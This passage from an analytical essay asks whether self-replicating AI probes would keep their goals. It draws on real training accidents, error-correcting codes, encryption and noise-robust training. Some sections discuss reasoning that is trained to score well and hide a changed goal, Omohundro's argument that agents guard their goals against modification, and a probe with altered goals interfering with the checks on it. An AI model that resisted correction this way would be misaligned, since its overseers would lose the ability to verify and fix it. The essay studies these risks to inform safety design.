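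After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The Nerdy personality later accounted for only 2.5 per cent of replies but two-thirds of all uses of the word, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply with that personality as without it. During training, its use grew at almost the same relative rate in replies without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to replies with it.

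OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which models write text containing the rewarded habit and the company uses some of that text for further training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and later removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to its programming tool to suppress these mentions.

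Correcting the reward rule would therefore not be enough for a probe that trains its offspring partly on its own records, because the records could pass on what the faulty rule had taught. The goblins were a habit of speech, and no model pursued them as a goal.

#### Errors that go unnoticed for longer

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of a Claude model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to the reward function. The same error affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows how it reached its answer. That would make a changed goal harder to detect, but the error is not evidence that a goal changed. Anthropic's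 August 2026 risk report also has a section on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, according to the contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The accidents that developers have described in detail differ widely in how long they lasted:

| Accident | What changed | When it took effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text model, 2019 | Signs in the training code | During training | One overnight run |
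| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt, text undisclosed | At once | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | About 190 words of old instructions | At once | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A new reward signal and other changes | After training | About five days from first release |
| OpenAI's goblins | One reward that scored badly | After training, across several models | Months |

Errors in prompts were short-lived because the public saw the results immediately and the developer could delete the text or switch the chatbot off. A reward error changes the model's weights during training, so correcting the reward afterwards does not fix a model that has already been trained. On a distant probe, nobody would be there to notice a corrupted instruction or delete it.

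### Faulty specifications that only made a system worse

Changing the written part of a specification can also affect a model's skill. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. The line, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Broader tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line after four days.

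Nobody had changed the model's weights, and it still wrote programs for its users, though slightly worse ones. The model presumably also uses the text between steps to work out what to do next, so limiting the length of that text limited its reasoning. If a probe's planner were a language model, an error in its written goal could reduce its skill in the same way. The earlier assumption that an error in a goal module doesn't affect the planner is safer when the goal is a table of numbers.

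In the same weeks, a coding error in the software that stored Claude's earlier reasoning caused the opposite kind of fault. It deleted the reasoning after every turn, so the model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools, although its task had not changed. Anthropic adds that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests at first reproduced the problems users reported, partly because the various faults affected different users at different times. A modest loss of skill can therefore be as hard to notice as a change in conduct.

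Published cases in which a faulty reward simply produced a useless model are much rarer, though such failures are probably not rarer in practice. A researcher whose model writes gibberish fixes the code and starts again, and has little reason to report it. Ziegler and colleagues say that a bug in any part of their system for collecting ratings during training would break the whole process, but they describe no such failure. They gave the reversed reward sign its own section and called it remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad".

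Testing before release adds a second bias by filtering out updates that damage skill, much as selection removes mutant probes that cannot fly. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which cause a sharp drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. An update that badly damaged GPT-4o's mathematics would probably have failed its tests and not been released. The known accidents are therefore mostly ones that left skill intact, so counting them cannot provide an estimate of f, the share of goal errors that produce a different working goal.

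The record is also a poor basis for comparing the two designs. Developers often edit prompts and rewards by hand, but not individual weights, so human mistakes will appear mainly in the explicit parts, regardless of which parts are more vulnerable to cosmic rays. No one has counted comparable faults in the integrated parts. If a corrupted weight made a chatbot slightly ruder, there would be no edit to trace, and its developer might attribute the change to training or never notice it.

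## How well error correction protects each design

A developer with a second copy of that chatbot's weights could find the corrupted weight by comparing the two files. The comparison wouldn't show which file was right, but adding a third copy would. Protecting stored information always relies on storing extra data, and this works the same way for goals and skills because both are strings of bits.

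### Checksums, codes and votes

A checksum, the short number that Wiley thought might be enough to protect a probe's program, detects errors but does not correct them. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a badly scrambled file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) propose using the checksum as an activation key. If the number is wrong, construction stops, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

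A parent probe often only needs to detect errors, because it still has its own program and can copy the damaged part again. But a large network has to be checked in pieces. If one bit in a billion is copied wrongly, each copy of a 10¹²-bit network would have about 1,000 errors, and the parent would never produce a clean one. If the parent checks the copy in blocks of 10⁴ bits, only one block in 100,000 would need to be copied again.

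An error-correcting code also locates the error. The Hamming (7,4) code stores four bits of data with three check bits. The number 10, the original weight on making copies, is 1010 in binary. The code puts these bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, then chooses the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

| Group | Positions it covers |
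|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The stored word is 1011010. If an error flips its fifth bit, the weight changes from 10 to 14. Groups 1 and 4 then each contain an odd number of 1s, but group 2 doesn't. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the computer takes the fifth bit to be wrong and flips it back. Two errors in the same word would make the computer flip a third bit that was right.

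Spacecraft use stronger codes. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) describes a standard Reed–Solomon code that adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 damaged bytes in the resulting block, however many bits are wrong in each. The code therefore handles clustered errors well, since a run of up to 121 wrong bits touches at most 16 bytes.

Majority voting is simpler but uses more memory. The probe stores several full copies of a file and takes the most common value of each bit.

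### How many errors remain

With three copies, the vote on a bit is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. There are three pairs, and both copies in a pair are wrong with probability p², so the residual error rate (the rate of errors left after correction) is about 3p². With five copies, it is about 10p³. The table shows the expected number of wrong bits over the 10¹¹ copyings that would fill the galaxy, for the goal module of 10⁴ bits and for a whole system of 10¹² bits.

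| Copies stored | Goal module, p = 10⁻¹⁵ | Whole system, p = 10⁻¹⁵ | Goal module, p = 10⁻⁹ | Whole system, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 |

The higher error rate may be the more realistic starting point. Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits and that a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable, a figure they get by dividing the first rate by a maximum population of a million machines. By the same rule, a fleet of 10¹¹ probes would need a rate of 10⁻²⁰, which five copies would provide but three would not.

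A Reed–Solomon code protects far better than voting and needs much less extra memory (14 per cent). A block fails only if at least 17 of its 255 bytes are damaged. If each bit independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, about one block in 10¹¹¹ fails, and all the copies of a whole network in the fleet contain fewer than 10²⁰ blocks. The figure of 10⁻¹¹¹ isn't realistic, because something the calculation leaves out would go wrong far sooner, but ordinary copying errors would no longer be the main concern.

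Error-correcting codes can therefore make errors in stored data negligible in both designs. A small goal module can be heavily protected with very little extra storage. Six extra copies of it take up 7,500 bytes, compared with 750 gigabytes for six extra copies of the whole network. If the designers protect the goal module more heavily than the rest, the separated design becomes more reliable, but only against errors in the module itself. They would have to protect the capability module as well to prevent errors of reference, such as a probe mistaking comets for planets.

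Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, answers Sagan's worry about evolving probes with error-correcting codes. Ellery treats a line of probes as a communications channel that carries the first probe's program to its descendants. Information theory shows that suitable codes can make errors in such a channel as rare as the designer wants. Living cells are limited by the energy needed for physical repair, but correcting a stored bit only means flipping it. Ellery adds that a program has to survive just 23 generations of copying to spread through the galaxy. Kowald's assumptions imply lines of about 10,000 generations, but even over a line that long, with five redundant copies and a raw error rate of 10⁻⁹, the chance of an error anywhere in the network is about one in ten billion.

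Ellery also recommends deeper coding for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. Engineers could easily follow this advice for a table of priorities, because they know which bits hold the priority given to copying. In an integrated network, they don't know which weights influence the number of offspring, so they would have to protect every weight equally.

### Errors in storage

Bits can also flip between one copying and the next, such as during Kowald's 500-year flights. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, and the probe stores three copies of a 10¹²-bit network and corrects them by majority vote. If it does this only on arrival, about 22 bits are expected to be wrong afterward. If it does this every day, the expected number falls to about 0.0001, because two copies of the same bit would have to flip on the same day to cause an error.

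*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) applies this reasoning to much longer periods. It argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Error correction would correct flipped bits, and widely separated copies would survive local disasters. At the error rate just given, five copies with daily repair would preserve a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years with about a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors, while three copies would leave around two million errors.

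The case for error correction is simplest when an AI keeps its values in a separate file, because preserving the file preserves the values, however much the AI learns. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that humans seem to store values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI stored its values that way, new experiences could change them even if error correction kept every copy exact.

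### Why an agent would guard its own goals

An AI may also help to protect its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a rational agent uses its current utility function to judge any change to that function. In his example, an agent that loves books has reason to prevent a change that would make it burn them, because it expects the burning to do great harm by its current standards.

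He also described exceptions. An agent short of memory might discard rarely used parts of its utility function, and another might gain from changing its goals if other agents could see the change. For example, an agent that visibly came to value revenge might deter attackers. The first exception doesn't apply to a small goal module, because it takes so little memory to store.

An agent with an explicit utility function can guard its goals more easily than one whose values are spread through a network, because it can compare that function with a stored original instead of having to compare everything. Either kind of parent could still check a daughter's complete program. It should do so before switching the daughter on, because a daughter that is running with altered goals has reason to guard those goals and could interfere with the check.

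### Errors that coding can miss

#### Shared faults

Voting relies on the copies failing independently. If one copying in a billion went wrong in machinery shared by the copies, such as the circuit that counts the votes, about 100 probes in the fleet would be affected, however many copies each probe stored. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Sterpone and Violante in which up to 13 per cent of radiation upsets could escape triple redundancy in a type of programmable chip. The upsets corrupted the chip's configuration memory, which disrupted the redundancy meant to mask errors.

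Adding a checker for the checker seems to start an endless regress. Von Neumann showed in 1956 that it can end, because the voters can be duplicated too. If one layer of voting reduces an error rate ε to cε², where c is a constant, then after k layers the rate is

εₖ = (1/c)(cε)^(2ᵏ)

With c = 3 and one failure per 100 operations, three layers reduce the failure rate to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. But if cε is greater than 1, each layer increases the failure rate.

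Von Neumann's formula also applies only if failures are independent, so it doesn't cover a software bug present in every voter. Designers can reduce this risk by using different hardware or software in each voter. The Space Shuttle had four computers that voted together and a fifth with independently written backup software. A parent and daughter probe could check the same file with different circuits and programs.

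Many shared faults would damage so much data that the new probe couldn't work. A fault that loads an earlier mission's goals is more dangerous, because the old file is intact and has a valid checksum. To catch this fault, the probe must check that the file is the right one as well as undamaged.

#### Errors made before encoding

An error-correcting code protects whatever data it encodes, including mistakes. Suppose a probe decodes its goals, an error changes the weight on copying from 10 to 138, and the probe then encodes the table again for its daughter. The new check bits will match the wrong number. The same happens if the probe computes a new checksum from the corrupted table.

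Copying the encoded file without decoding it avoids new errors during re-encoding. Passing on the original checksum, instead of calculating a new one, allows each daughter's file to be checked against a number fixed before the first launch. Neither step helps if the builders encoded the wrong goal.

A small goal module can also be checked from outside the fleet. Merkle proposed a broadcast architecture for replicators, in which the machines receive instructions from a central source and carry no complete blueprint. A home civilisation could likewise transmit the probes' goals continuously as a reference. At one bit per second, sending 10⁴ bits would take less than three hours and sending 10¹² bits about 32,000 years. This would work only while the civilisation kept transmitting and the probes could still receive and recognise the signal.

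#### Errors in manufacturing

Some errors can be inherited without any change to the program. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint is unchanged. Yudkowsky compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without a DNA mutation.

A manufacturing fault could alter goals if the goals were part of the hardware. Ellery and Eiben propose printing analogue neural circuits for a self-replicating lunar machine, with each connection's weight fixed by physical components. A printer that drifted slightly could change those weights in every machine it built. Digital error-correcting codes can't fix a resistor whose resistance is 2 per cent too high, although the machine could compare the finished circuit with a digital specification and reject the circuit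 if it didn't match.

Measurements need standards that don't drift. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* points out that modern units are ultimately based on physical constants, such as the speed of light, which a probe could measure at any star. However, no measurement at another star could show whether the probe's makers wanted a survey. Natural selection can weed out probes that fly or build badly, but the original goal can be checked only against a stored or transmitted record. This is a good reason to store goals digitally even if the rest of the machine is analogue.

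A reply in the debate around *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* rejects the idea that an aligned AI could give its successor enough error correction to remain uncorrupted until the end of the universe, because codes don't have the same power "across levels of abstraction". A code can restore a bit, but it can't establish that the machine still understands the goal or that its actions have the intended effects. This broader objection is a sound warning about overall safety, but it doesn't weaken the case that codes can prevent accidental changes to a stored goal.

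#### Systems that keep learning

Learning is meant to change weights, and a checksum can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. Ellery and Eiben would therefore fix the weights of their lunar machine before it starts work. They acknowledge that this is difficult because analogue circuits vary when made and need some adjustment afterwards.

A separated design can freeze its goal module while its capability module keeps learning, but the goal's terms may come to refer to something else. An integrated design can't freeze its goals separately from its capabilities. It could keep its original weights under error correction and return to them periodically, or have the original version review the current version's plans. Returning to the original weights discards what the system has learned since launch, unless it keeps a separate record that the restored version can consult. That record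 could carry over some of the influence that the reset was meant to remove.

#### Whether mutation would return

Living things have never evolved perfect copying, and some people expect self-replicating machines to keep mutating too. One reason is what biologists call the drift barrier. Selection improves copying only while further improvement makes a noticeable difference to survival. Once errors are rare enough, selection no longer favors a zero error rate over a tiny one, and the copying machinery can become less accurate until errors affect survival again.

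An engineered code avoids this slide as long as it also protects the program that runs it. If that program has 10⁶ bits, keeping five copies at a raw error rate of 10⁻⁹ leaves about 10⁻⁹ expected errors in it across the whole fleet. A shared fault could still disable the checks in one probe. Its descendants would then accumulate errors at the uncorrected rate, and might copy themselves slightly faster because they spent no time on checking. Ellery and Eiben concede that coding slows evolution but does not stop it.

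A limit on the number of generations could contain such a line. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) considers a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten at each cell division and stop human cells from dividing after about 50 divisions. A probe with 20 permitted generations left would give its daughters 19, whatever their goals. But cancer cells can keep dividing by maintaining their telomeres, and Ellery finds that artificial counters would be vulnerable to a similar failure. The counter would therefore need as much protection as the goals. Ellery and Eiben's other safeguards, such as withholding sodium and chlorine that a lunar machine must import from Earth, would not work for an interstellar probe.

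### Making damage to the goal fatal

Designers can also try to ensure that any error they fail to correct destroys the machine. Freitas and Merkle argue that small changes to a safe replicator should reliably produce machines that don't work. They explain that von Neumann's design, by contrast, could withstand some mutations because he wanted to know how machines could become more complicated through evolution. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida that found self-replicating programs in which every possible mutation prevented further replication.

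Freitas and Merkle expect human designs to be naturally brittle, because engineers don't create them through a series of small random changes that each had to work. Schulte and colleagues made random edits to ordinary software, and their results are evidence against relying on this brittleness. A table of priorities is even less brittle than ordinary software.

#### Encrypted instructions

The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler helped to found, recommends in its guidelines for molecular nanotechnology that a self-replicating device encrypt any instructions it carries for its own manufacture. The purpose is to make any replication error randomise the instructions. The device has to decrypt them before using them, and a small error in the encrypted version produces nonsense.

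Whether encryption protects the goals depends on the cipher. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a key, so a flipped bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit of the message, and the cipher gives no protection. A block cipher such as AES mixes 128 bits at a time, so one wrong bit can scramble the whole block. But 128 bits would hold four of the probe's 32-bit weights, and four random weights still define a goal. With random weights on surveys and copies, the probe would abandon surveying and build four copies about three times in eight. Single-bit errors in the unencrypted table caused this one time in eight. Encrypting only the goal module with a block cipher would therefore increase the danger.

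For encryption to help, an error in the goals must also scramble something the probe can't work without. Designers could use a method that mixes the entire file, so that the error also ruins the code for building and flying. That gives a separated design some of the protection that people hope to get from integration. The probe would still need to copy the encrypted file directly, because encryption doesn't protect a decrypted version in working memory.

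Without error correction, making every error fatal would destroy about one copy of the 10¹²-bit system in a thousand at p = 10⁻¹⁵, and almost every copy at p = 10⁻⁹. The designers should therefore encrypt the file first and then add an error-correcting code. The code would repair ordinary errors, and encryption would make most of the remaining errors stop the copy from working. A checksum could also stop a corrupted probe, but one faulty instruction might make the probe ignore the result, whereas a scrambled program would fail without any check.

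#### Networks that lose their skills

Researchers have tried to create a similar link inside neural networks, mainly to stop people from retraining published models for harmful purposes. Henderson and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* (2023) describes a small experiment with a language model that could identify people's professions from their biographies. Special training made the model hard to adapt to identify gender but had little effect on how well it identified professions.

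*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that trains a model so that changes that improve it at harmful tasks make it worse at legitimate ones. Retraining the model on harmful examples therefore also damages its general ability. In tests, the models stayed useful for legitimate tasks and resisted mild harmful retraining, but their performance collapsed under stronger retraining. SEAM requires an extra stage of training on both harmful and harmless examples. It also requires information about how one update would change the effect of the next, which the researchers had to approximate to keep the computation manageable.

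SEAM is the closest existing equivalent to encrypted instructions for an integrated design, but it doesn't show that copying errors would have the same result. Retraining pushes the weights in a particular direction, and random errors rarely move them far that way. The coupling could be more useful for an integrated probe that keeps learning, if its designers had anticipated the kind of harmful learning it might undergo.

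### Training a network to tolerate errors

A different approach is to make a network's goals survive more damage. Chen and colleagues added fresh random noise, at a level of 0.01, to all the weights at each step of training, then adjusted the weights to improve the noisy network's predictions. This favours settings that work well even when slightly disturbed. They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights. It learned more slowly than a normally trained copy at first but gradually narrowed the gap, and it tolerated considerably more noise afterwards. It also lost less of its earlier ability when trained on a new set of instructions. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, and it had no safety training that noise could have damaged.

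Making only the skills more tolerant of errors could increase the danger. In the earlier illustration, goals shifted after 10,000 small errors and skills failed after 40,000. If training doubled the displacement that skills could survive, they would fail after 160,000 errors. The range in which a probe had altered goals but working skills would then be five times as wide.

Liu and colleagues applied a related method to safety. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they nudged the model's weights in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compared its performance on the safety examples, and moved the weights in whichever direction gave the better result. They concentrated these changes on the layers where noise and rounding had harmed safety most. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B under their strongest weight noise. The last three columns show harmful compliance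 on the same three measures as before.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.599 | 0.167 | 0.223 | 0.283 |
| After ordinary safety training | 0.602 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.147 |
| After the additional refinement | 0.614 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.156 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The refinement reduced harmful compliance slightly on two measures and increased it slightly on the third. In a separate test that did not select vulnerable layers, the refinement made no difference at this noise level. It helped more when the researchers rounded both weights and activations to four bits, lowering harmful compliance from 0.250 to 0.177 as measured by Llama Guard 3. The refinement took about two and a half minutes, 13 per cent of the time taken by the ordinary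 safety training. That earlier training slightly reduced accuracy without noise, from 0.678 to 0.665.

These methods suit analogue circuits, where many weights are likely to have small errors, better than digital memory, where one flipped bit can change a weight enormously. A limit on the size of each weight would catch many of the large digital errors with much less overhead. For example, if flipping the highest exponent bit changed a weight from 0.01 to 655, the check could set the weight to zero, leaving it only 0.01 away from its original value.
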